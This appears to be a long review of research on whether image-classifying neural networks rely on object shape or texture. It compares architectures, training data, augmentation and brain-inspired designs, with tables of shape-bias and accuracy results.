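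The best-controlled comparison covered 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with identical settings. The more accurate networks had a higher shape bias and gave more shape answers, but texture answers showed no clear trend. With augmentation, shape bias had instead risen as accuracy fell. One explanation is that better architectures extract more shape information, which raises accuracy on photographs, while augmentation makes texture less usable, which lowers it.

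*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found the same two patterns in 2026 with a different set of networks. Unlike the earlier comparison, it includes networks whose receptive fields differ greatly. The convolutional networks below were all trained with random crops and no other augmentation.

| Network | Receptive field in pixels | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 6.5% | 46.4% |
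| BagNet-33 | 33 | 6.2% | 64.2% |
| AlexNet | 167 | 26.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 11.3% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 22.2% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 29.4% | 78.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 1,311 | 50.4% | 77.3% |

The upward trend is weak, and AlexNet does not fit it. It is much stronger when the researchers test shape alone, using outline drawings with no competing texture. Across the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between receptive field and success on these drawings is 0.94. The researchers note that this does not prove causation, since networks with large receptive fields also tend to be deeper. The BagNets provide some of the missing evidence, because they are ResNet-50s with most of the wider filters removed.

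### Shape information that the network does not use

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode their shape. The 2019 draft gives the example of a fabric salesman who calls an armchair "velvet" while knowing that it is an armchair. To test for this, the team froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and fed them the cue-conflict images. At several layers, they trained one linear classifier (which only takes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs) to identify the shape and another to identify the texture. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

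At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers recovered the shape of 77.9% of images and the texture of 65.6%. At the corresponding point in ResNet-50, they recovered the shape of 66.2% and the texture of 80.9%. When this ResNet-50 classified the images itself, it gave the shape answer only 15.7% of the time. Much of the shape information thus gets through the convolutional layers but has little influence on the answer.

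In both networks, shape became harder to recover after that point. In ResNet-50, the next step averages each feature map over all positions, which discards the arrangement of the parts. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith write that the final layers seem to remove shape information. A conference reviewer objected that a last layer cannot alter the layers before it and can only weight some of their outputs more than others. That is true of the last layer, but the averaging step and AlexNet's fully connected layers compute new representations, which can contain less shape information than their inputs.

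The linear classifiers were an easy test because they were trained on cue-conflict images with the correct labels. In a stricter test, described in the appendix, the researchers classified each cue-conflict image by a vote among the five images whose representations near the end of the network were most similar to its own. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the vote matched the image's texture 60.5% of the time and its shape 4.3%. So shape is present in the network's representations, but texture dominates them. AlexNet was far more even, with 12.6% for texture and 10.2% for shape.

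These results fit what Mummadi and colleagues found when they retrained only the normalization parameters, and help explain why new data can shift the preference so quickly.

### Whether the data matter most

The 2019 draft, which had no SimCLR comparison and tested no augmentation except cropping, concluded that convolutional networks seem predisposed to learn texture whatever the objective. The 2020 version, which added the longer series of augmentations, concluded that "the statistics of the training dataset are the most important factor". The published abstract went further and attributed the difference between networks and people to the data rather than to their "internal workings". One reviewer objected that the training objective is surely part of those workings, and the study had shown that it has some effect.

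Later papers have repeated the ranking. Golpayegani and colleagues write that augmentation affects shape bias far more than the type of network or the objective does, but they cite earlier work for this and did not themselves compare architectures.

The ranking compares ranges of shape bias that were produced in different ways. The team chose and combined augmentations to raise shape bias, and kept going until it reached 62.2%, but nobody selected the architectures for that purpose. Engineers designed most of them for accuracy on ImageNet, and neuroscientists designed the CORnets to model the brain. An equally thorough search for architectures with a high shape bias might have produced a wider range. The long series of augmentations also used only ResNet-50, so the results don't show how much the shape bias of another network would have changed.

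The two later collections give different answers depending on which models are included. With the architecture fixed at ResNet-50, the 48 training methods that Gavrikov and Keuper collected give shape biases from 13% to 81%, a range of 68 points. With augmentation held to random crops, the convolutional networks in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* run from 5% to 50%, a range of 45 points. The wider range for training methods favours training as the source of the preference, but stylized images and adversarial training account for the top of that range. Without them it shrinks to 39 points, less than the range for architectures. The architecture range also shrinks, to 19 points, without InceptionV3, which scores far above every other network in the group, and the BagNets, which their designers restricted to small patches.

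The evidence that data matters more than architecture is good for ordinary convolutional networks, where changing the augmentation can shift shape bias more than swapping one standard network for another. It is weaker for architectures in general, because the 2020 comparison of architectures left out the networks most likely to differ.

There is also evidence that augmentation and architecture interact. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with the same set of augmentations. Random style transfer gave the highest shape bias in both, but the ResNet-50s' shape bias stayed well below the transformers' throughout. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) found that, in networks that label every pixel of near-infrared images from cars, the same augmentation could move one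 architecture towards shape and another towards texture. Where that happens, augmentation has no single effect to rank against that of architecture.

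## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared architectures before vision transformers came into wide use. Several studies in 2021 found that transformers relied more on shape than convolutional networks did. But the transformers in those studies often had more parameters or were trained with stronger augmentation, so the results did not show that attention was responsible. Later comparisons removed some of these differences in size and training.

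### Why attention might favour shape

In a vision transformer, the first layer can already combine a patch showing a cat's ear with one showing its tail. Most filters in a ResNet cover at most 3×3 positions, so the network combines information about the ear and the tail only after many layers. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, suggest that such local connections can lose the global context and so encourage a network to classify by texture.

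ResNet-50's receptive field is larger than the image, but the pixels near the center of that field have most of the influence. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, mapped this smaller "effective" receptive field and found that increasing a ResNet's depth from 101 to 152 layers hardly enlarged it.

Attention lets a network compare distant patches but does not force it to, and attention layers can learn to act like convolutions. A network that does compare distant patches may still not rely on outlines. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe et al., 2021) reports that shuffling an image's patches, which breaks outlines apart, reduced accuracy less in transformers than in convolutional networks.

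### The first comparisons

Tuli and colleagues compared four vision transformers with one ResNet-50. All five had trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and then on the smaller ImageNet. The transformers had a higher shape bias. Pretraining data cannot explain the difference, but model size might, because the smaller transformers had more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and the larger ones had about twelve times as many.

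The team then fine-tuned the ResNet-50 and one of the smaller transformers on photographs altered with rotation, masking, edge filtering, blur, colour distortion and noise. Shape bias rose by similar amounts in both. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, and more for the ResNet-50. This small crossed design gave no sign that augmentation works on only one kind of network. However, the comparison is confounded because the transformer's initial learning rate was ten times the ResNet-50's, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had found that a higher learning rate can raise shape bias by itself.

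Naseer and colleagues compared two models of similar size: ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. DeiT is a training recipe that lets transformers learn from ImageNet without a larger dataset. DeiT-S had the higher shape bias, but its recipe includes heavy augmentation that the standard ResNet-50 recipe lacks.

DeiT-S trained on stylized images without the extra augmentation reached a shape bias of 93%, compared with 81% for ResNet-50 trained on such images, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 52.5%, against 60.2% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, which may have lowered its shape bias. Even if architecture caused the whole 12-point gap, the gap would be small compared with the 60 points that ResNet-50 gained from the change of data.

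Naseer and colleagues also gave DeiT-S a second output, trained to match the predictions of a ResNet-50 that had been trained on stylized images. The ordinary output had a shape bias of 39% and the second had 47%, although both used the same layers. As in the tests on frozen networks, the preference depended partly on how the last step weighted information the network had already extracted.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the broadest of the early studies, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. But some of the highest scores came from adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and these scores rose steadily with the strength of the adversarial training.

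This survey's often-cited conclusion that dataset size matters most is about accuracy on distorted images, not shape bias. In a regression across the 52 models, training on more than ImageNet had a clear effect on this accuracy (p < 0.001). Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.86), though it interacted with dataset size (p = 0.017). The sample included only five plain vision transformers, plus CLIP, which differed from the standard networks in having a transformer architecture, 400 million training images, and captions in place of class labels.

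A smaller analysis in the appendix bears more directly on architecture and data. It compares which images two models get wrong. Two accurate models agree on most images by chance, so the score corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would both be right on 90.25% of images and both wrong on 0.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. κ is 0 when the models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. The table lists κ between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks.

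| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary photographs | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, ordinary photographs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, stylized photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

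On every set of images, the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs shared at least slightly more errors with a transformer trained on ordinary photographs than with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a dataset contains certain shortcuts and that any sufficiently flexible network finds the same ones. The BagNet fits this explanation, because its tiny receptive field keeps it from detecting some of those shortcuts and most of the core features. On sketches and silhouettes, that restriction changed the errors more than stylizing the training data did.

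### Matching the training recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to remove differences in training recipe. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the two networks reached almost the same accuracy. They then tested both on stylized photographs, which neither had trained on. This test measures how well a network recognises objects without their usual texture, but not which cue it follows when two cues conflict.

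| Network and recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 76.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 13.0% |

ResNet-50 did not improve when trained with the transformer's full recipe, but using only the parts that suited it closed about half of the gap. The best version kept ResNet-50's own optimizer and used two of the transformer's three main augmentations, leaving out CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph onto another. Bai and colleagues searched for the best recipe only for ResNet-50, so the remaining gap of 2.2 points is stronger evidence of an effect of architecture.

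Bai and colleagues also trained each network to imitate the other. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S reached 9.8% on stylized images, well short of its teacher. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 reached 11.9%, higher than its teacher's 8.2%. Something in the transformer's structure evidently helps. Bai and colleagues conclude that it is attention, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

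Two of their results show how easily a difference in robustness can be attributed to the wrong cause. In one test, an attacker pastes small patches of texture onto a photograph to mislead the network. DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 47.7%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Adding CutMix augmentation to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, so augmentation could account for the whole gap. In the other test, the team gave both networks adversarial training and then attacked them with tiny changes to the pixels. ResNet-50 scored 32.3% and DeiT-S 40.3%. The gap disappeared when the team gave ResNet-50 the transformer's activation function, a simple formula that each unit applies to its input. The activation function is part of the architecture but separate from attention.

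ResNet-50 may also be unrepresentative of convolutional networks in general, since it is several years older than the transformers. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trained all its networks with the same recipe and found that ResNet-50 was still less robust than DeiT-S. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) found the same. But in that second study a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, was more robust than Swin, a transformer that applies attention within one window of the image at a time. Neither study measured shape bias, but their results make it risky to draw conclusions about convolution from ResNet-50 alone.

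### Large filters without attention

If a wide view favours shape, a convolutional network with large filters should rely on shape too. Ding and colleagues built such a network, RepLKNet, by following Swin's general layout but replacing attention with convolutions that use filters of up to 31×31 positions. Each filter processes only one feature map, which limits the computation and the number of parameters. Enlarging the filters from 3×3 in all four stages to 31×31, 29×29, 27×27 and 13×13 increased the computation by 18.6% and the number of parameters by 10.4%.

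RepLKNet had a higher shape bias than both Swin and convolutional networks with small filters, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its large effective receptive field. By contrast, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested a ResNet with local attention, which covers only a small area around each position, and found it no more biased towards shape than the ordinary ResNet.

RepLKNet is good evidence that attention is not necessary for a higher shape bias. It does not show that large filters match attention over the whole image, because Swin attends only within windows 7 to 12 positions across. The width of the view is probably not the only factor, since *UniRepLKNet* (2023) describes a later large-filter network that made 20% more decisions by shape than RepLKNet, although both had trained on the full ImageNet collection.

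### Training on captions

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a stronger convolutional network that uses 7×7 filters and borrows several design details from transformers. The study compared the two architectures under two training methods. In the basic comparison, ConvNeXt had 89 million parameters and the vision transformer 87 million. One version of each was trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet, and both reached 85.5% accuracy. The other versions were trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web using CLIP, a method in which the network learns to match images with their captions.

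The table gives shape bias for four sizes of network. The "Base" row shows the comparison just described. The Large and Huge CLIP networks were trained on a dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs.

| Size | ConvNeXt, labels | Vision transformer, labels | ConvNeXt, CLIP | Vision transformer, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.6% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Base | 33.3% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Large | 39.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 53.9% |
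| Huge | 41.3% | 57.1% | 67.0% | 58.5% |

At Base size, ConvNeXt scores 12.6 points higher with CLIP training than with labels, and the transformer scores 6.6 points higher. The gap between the architectures shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.5. Vishniakov and colleagues think ConvNeXt may score lower with labels because convolution is local. If so, a different training method was enough to make up for that locality.

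Which architecture relies more on shape depends on how the networks were trained. At Huge size, the transformer's lead grows to 15.8 points when the networks are trained with labels, but ConvNeXt overtakes it and leads by 8.5 points when they are trained with CLIP. The transformer has 632 million parameters and ConvNeXt has 350 million, so size may account for part of the transformer's lead with labels, but it cannot explain ConvNeXt's lead with CLIP.

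However, CLIP training changes the images, their number and the objective together, and the networks trained on labels also had a final round of training on ImageNet that the CLIP networks did not. Vishniakov and colleagues used models that were already trained and point out that they could not control the number or quality of the training examples. The results show that something about CLIP training raises shape bias, especially in ConvNeXt, but they don't show whether the cause is the captions or the larger and more varied set of images.

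### How scale changes the comparison

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a transformer of that size, one of the highest recorded. People score 96%, and most earlier models score 20–30%. The network had trained on about 4 billion images before a final round of training on ImageNet, so its size and its data both far exceeded those of the earlier models. There was no convolutional network of similar size to compare it with.

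Results for the networks trained on labels in the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that size itself affects shape bias. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet shape bias rose from the Small to the Huge version by 22 points in the transformer and about 10 points in ConvNeXt. The effect also depends on which part of a model grows. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examined models that combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. A larger language model shifted shape bias by only a few points, and in no consistent direction.

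More data might also reduce the influence of architecture, because the examples then settle more of what the inductive bias would otherwise decide. The largest test of this idea concerns the brain. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, took more than 600 image networks and measured how well each one's internal outputs could predict recordings from the brains of people and macaques who saw the same images. They describe the results with the curve

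S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the match with the brain and X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The other four letters stand for constants fitted to the data. As X grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S levels off at E. Two kinds of network that differ in A but have the same E would start far apart and end up together.

The architectures differed widely when trained on few images. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate brain, did well after very little training, while vision transformers lagged. The gaps narrowed with more images, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Adding images also helped more than adding parameters.

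Only the general pattern is likely to carry over to shape bias, because matching the brain is different from preferring shape. CORnet-S, for example, relies on texture about as much as an ordinary ResNet-50. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, transformers tend to have a stronger shape bias than convolutional networks, whereas they started behind in the brain comparison. The figures for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer only partly support convergence. The gap nearly closed at Base size with 400 million image-caption pairs, but it reopened at Large and Huge size with 2 billion pairs, with ConvNeXt ahead.

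### Camera traces as a shortcut

A larger dataset can also contain shortcuts that a test of shape against texture would miss. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the rarely noticed traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels, such as those from JPEG compression. These traces can predict what a photograph shows. In a collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in lens aperture.

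The team first compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. They measured the association between compression settings and labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was low in both datasets, at 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21K, but networks trained on ImageNet-21K were consistently more sensitive to compression traces. This held for ConvNeXt and for three kinds of vision transformer, so attention did not prevent this sensitivity.

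Because the training recipes also differed slightly, the team ran a controlled test with ResNet-50:

1. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class.
2. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. At *p* = 0 compression reveals nothing about the class, and at *p* = 100% it reveals as much as possible.
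3. They trained a new network for each value of *p*.
4. They classified test images by their similarity to labelled examples. In one condition, only the examples of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, only the examples of wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how far compression sways the answer.

The difference grew as *p* rose. Strong links also lowered accuracy on the original test images and raised it on test images with the same artificial links. This is the usual pattern of a shortcut, and only the data had changed. The networks also became better at identifying other traces, such as resizing and the make of the camera, so they had not merely memorised the 22 settings.

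A second experiment used CLIP training on three sets of 6.4 million web images, with weak, natural or strong links between camera settings and topics. Strong links made the network more sensitive to camera traces, and weak links tended to make it less sensitive. The network trained on weak links was also the best at recognising what the images showed.

Training ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet with colour changes, blur and conversion to grey made it much less sensitive to both compression and camera traces. Blur and colour distortion also raised shape bias in the work on texture.

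## Copying human vision in the training images or in the network

Blur and colour distortion make networks less dependent on texture and camera traces. Infants' vision is at first blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, and people grow up to recognise objects mainly by shape. Some researchers suspect a connection and have tried to reproduce it in machines. One team applied the limits of infant vision to the training images, while others built features of the eye and brain into the network.

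### Training images that improve with age

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted curves to three abilities. Each pass through the training data stands for a fixed number of months. Before an image reaches the network, a program adjusts it to the current age *t* in months:

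- **Sharpness.** The program blurs the image. The width of the blur in pixels is σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* ÷ (100*x*), where *w* is the width of the image and *x* is the acuity as an optician would write it. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those whose power is below *T* = *P* × β × (1 − *C*) ÷ max(*t*/λ, 1). *P* is the power of the strongest wave, and *C* is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how strict the threshold is at birth and λ how fast it falls. If β is 0.0001 and *C* is 0, the image loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.
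- **Colour.** The program mixes the image with a grey copy, (1 − *S*) × grey + *S* × colour, where *S* rises from 0 in newborns to 1 in adults.

The team tried 48 settings of this "developmental visual diet" (DVD) on a small dataset and kept three. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias, and DVD-B is a compromise. Each pass through the training data represents four months of age in DVD-P, two in DVD-B and one in DVD-S, so DVD-P reaches the age of 25 after 75 passes, DVD-B after 150, and DVD-S only at the end of training, after 300.

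The main test used ResNet-50 and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-P raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 83% but was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network. DVD-S reached 90%, about the level of a four-year-old child. The shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 categories of cue-conflict images, so they are not strictly comparable with scores pooled over all images. The ordinary network's training also already encouraged shape bias, because the team avoided small random crops and used some blur and grey images in every training run.

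DVD-B also raised shape bias in eight other architectures (six convolutional networks and two vision transformers). Each result comes from a single training run. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all eight, but single runs don't reliably show which architecture gained most.

Contrast mattered more than sharpness. When the team let only some of the three abilities mature, shape bias was 41% with sharpness alone, 44% with sharpness and colour, and 73% with contrast alone, compared with 85% for all three. These are also single runs, so the gap between 41% and 44% means little. The weak effect of sharpness agrees with Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's small gain from ordinary blur. Blur removes even strong fine detail, while the contrast limit removes weak patterns at every scale. Lu and colleagues observe that the strong broad patterns carry most of an object's overall form, while the weak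 ones carry mostly leftover texture.

The order of the stages also mattered. In a control experiment with three runs per condition, the team shuffled the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in time. After the first 20 simulated months, networks trained in the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias, so the mixture of degraded images cannot account for the whole effect. Even DVD-P, which reached adult vision a quarter of the way through training, finished with a shape bias of 70%. This is surprising, because a network trained on stylized images went back to texture after further training on ordinary photographs. The gradual change may have helped, and so may the very small learning rate, which would tend to preserve what the network learned early on.

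A separate test used 6,874 pictures in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden shape, such as a cat made out of a medieval village. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of them, one trained on stylized images in 14.32%, and DVD-S in 36.21%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of three multimodal models of the time, scored 21.24%. DVD-P scored 16.43%, so the large rise in its shape bias came with a much smaller gain on this test.

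### Networks that follow a single pixel

One reason to build human limits into the network is that an ordinary one is easily distracted. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, to 224×224 pixels and replaced one pixel in each training image. The pixel's position and colour varied a little from image to image but clustered around values specific to the class. In a second version, they added black and white speckles whose density depended on the class, and in a third, they added noise that shifted the brightness by an amount specific to the class.

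VGG-16 and ResNet-101 were nearly perfect on new images with the same kind of pixel, which was one of 50,176 in each image. When the researchers swapped the pixels between classes, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, or lower, because the networks chose the class that the pixel had indicated in training. Without the pixel, VGG-16 did little better than guessing, though ResNet-101 could still recognise some of the objects.

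Training first on unaltered photographs did not stop the network from relying on the pixel. A VGG-16 that had learned to classify those photographs with nearly 90% accuracy scored 0% on images with swapped pixels after training on the marked ones. When only three of the ten classes had a telltale pixel, the network recognised the other seven by their ordinary features but still relied on the pixel for those three. Even when only 90% of the training images contained the pixel, accuracy on unmarked images fell from about 90% to about 70%.

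Malhotra and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks have no innate shape bias. Their experiment does rule out a bias strong enough to resist a better clue. The pixel gave nearly 100% accuracy, while the photographs alone gave about 90%, so using the shortcut improved the score, as in the X-ray study. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a network does when two features predict the label equally well.

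### Fixed filters at the front of the network

To make the network more like the brain, the same researchers replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with Gabor filters, a standard model of cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes send. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + γ²*y*′²) ÷ 2σ²) × cos(2π*x*′/λ + φ)

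Here *x*′ and *y*′ are the coordinates after rotation to the filter's orientation, and λ is now the width of one cycle of stripes in pixels. The first factor makes the patch fade with distance from its center. σ sets the patch's size, γ sets how elongated it is, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Eight orientations, four shifts and two degrees of elongation gave 64 filters, as many as in the original layer. Training could not change them. Each filter responds to an edge or bar of a certain width and orientation. A filter with wide stripes sums over many pixels, so a single odd pixel hardly affects its response.

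When λ was at least 4 or 5 pixels, accuracy was about the same whether the telltale pixels or speckles matched the class, pointed to another class or were absent. The brightness noise still had some influence. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from around 95% to around 70%. Part of that loss may come from using grey images and only one stripe width at a time. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a network with these filters would still use a shortcut broad enough to pass through them.

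Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, describes a more recent test by Kang and colleagues, who put fixed Gabor filters at the front of AlexNet. After training on photographs, the network recognised sketches well, which an ordinary AlexNet did not. Other kinds of filter worked less well, and so did Gabor filters that training could adjust. Both Gabor networks started with the same kind of filter, so the benefit came from keeping the filters fixed. Cutting up and shuffling the images hurt the network with fixed Gabor filters more than the ordinary one, which suggests that it relied more on shape. Freeman calls this a weak test of texture, however, and would prefer one with real materials such as bark and fur.

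### A simulated retina and visual cortex

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, measured shape bias directly. They added a simulated retina and thalamus in front of an existing simulation of V1, which has Gabor filters and random noise like that of real neurons. The new stage subtracts the image's average brightness, compares each point with its surroundings, scales the result by the local contrast and adds more noise. They set its parameters to match recordings from neurons and did not tune it for shape bias. They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet images processed by both stages. Their reported figures are averages over three runs.

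| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 75.4% |
| With simulated V1 | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| With simulated retina, thalamus and V1 | 48.9% | 70.4% |

The standard deviation of the shape bias between runs was at most 2.4 points, so the increases are much larger than the variation caused by the random seed. This is good evidence that changing the network can shift the preference even when the photographs stay the same.

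It is less clear that resemblance to the brain is responsible. Removing the adjustment for brightness, or the pathway that carries most of the colour and fine detail, made the simulation less faithful but raised shape bias considerably. The noise may also be partly responsible, since noise in the training images raised shape bias in experiments by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith.

Piper and colleagues also crossed their front end with PRIME, a data augmentation method that applies random distortions. This experiment measured robustness instead of shape bias. The table gives accuracy on images with tiny adversarial changes, images with noise, blur and similar damage, and images in different styles, such as cartoons and sketches.

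| Network | Adversarial changes | Damage | Changes of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| With the full front end | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| With PRIME | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| With both | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% |

The front end helped more against adversarial changes, and augmentation helped more against damage and changes of style. The researchers describe the gains as additive, but the gains overlap. On damaged images, for example, the front end added 2.8 points without PRIME and only 0.6 with it.

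### Keeping only the strongest responses

Few neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to any one picture. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) imitates this with a step called Top-K. In each feature map, the network keeps the strongest responses, for instance the top 20% of positions, and sets the rest to zero.

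Top-K raised shape bias even in networks that had already been trained, with no change to their weights or data. When AlexNet and VGG-16 kept only the top 10% or 20% of responses, their shape bias matched or exceeded that of the vision transformers in the comparison. The researchers attribute this to strong responses marking the parts of an object and weak ones filling in the texture. When they generated images to match only the weak responses, most of the structure disappeared and texture remained. This fits the finding that ordinary networks extract much more shape information than they use.

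The team also trained ResNet-18 with Top-K on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, three times each. Accuracy on stylized test images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% for one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose, by about two points, whereas the fixed filters lowered it. But these are small problems, and the team had picked classes with distinctive shapes, which makes shape an unusually good clue. It remains uncertain whether Top-K would also avoid lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs with a thousand classes, many of which are dog breeds.

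In a further version, the network kept only the positions of the strong responses and replaced their values with an average. It did about as well as the ordinary network or better on stylized images, with 56.8% and 53.1%, so where a feature occurs seems to matter more here than exactly how strong it is. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about three and six points.

### The dispute over what networks lack

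These experiments are part of a wider argument about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) is a reply to an article by Bowers and colleagues. Linsley and Serre summarize the article as arguing that networks match human accuracy by relying on different features than humans do, that this reflects limits of the networks' architecture, and that vision science may have to move on from them.

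Linsley and Serre accept that people and networks use different visual strategies, and think the problem is getting worse. Through an online game called ClickMe, they had people highlight the parts of a picture that help identify what it shows, covering about a quarter of ImageNet. People relied on animals' faces and on cars' wheels and headlights, while a vision transformer used the surrounding grass to recognise a hare. Among recent networks, the more accurate ones matched the parts people highlighted less closely.

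Linsley and Serre, however, blame "a mismatch in data diets and objective functions". Their main evidence is that adding the ClickMe marks to training brought networks much closer to people. This inference has the same weakness as the one from stylized images, since new data can correct a preference that the architecture helped to cause. The marks also give the network the results of human vision without the experience that produced that vision. Linsley and Serre would prefer training data closer to that experience, but they concede that attempts with first-person video have helped little, perhaps because the datasets were small. The developmental visual diet supports their position better than ClickMe does, because it needs no human marks.

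Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019), in *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, point out that animals with no visual experience already have an ordered arrangement of edge-detecting cells. This suggests that a brain, unlike a standard network, does not have to learn its first filters from images. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, compared how people and networks learn in an unfamiliar visual environment. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those predicted the category better. *Feature blindness* reports that networks followed the statistics of the new data, even when a network had been given a shape bias in advance and its convolutional layers had been frozen.

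That experiment casts serious doubt on whether training data alone can produce a lasting shape preference. It is weaker evidence that the human preference is inborn, because people come to such an experiment with years of visual experience, and a habit learned in childhood could be as hard to change as an inborn constraint. The result for the frozen network is also less striking than it sounds, because its last layers could still change which features it relied on.

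### Whether a filter differs from filtered images

Suppose *B* blurs an image and *f* is the rest of the network. An engineer can blur the training images and train *f* on them, or make *B* a fixed first layer and train *f*(*B*(*x*)) on sharp images. Either way, *f* receives the same input during training and learns the same weights. Lu and colleagues could therefore have run their whole schedule as a first layer that changes with age. That would arguably be closer to nature, since the limits on infants' vision come from their eyes and brains, not from the light that reaches them. Their schedule uses training images to imitate a change in the network.

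The two methods give the network different inputs after training. A network that had blur applied only to its training images now computes *f*(*x*) and receives all the fine detail, whereas one with a blur layer still computes *f*(*B*(*x*)) and never receives that detail. This may help to explain why the fixed filters lowered accuracy while DVD-P, which spent most of its training on ordinary images, slightly improved it.

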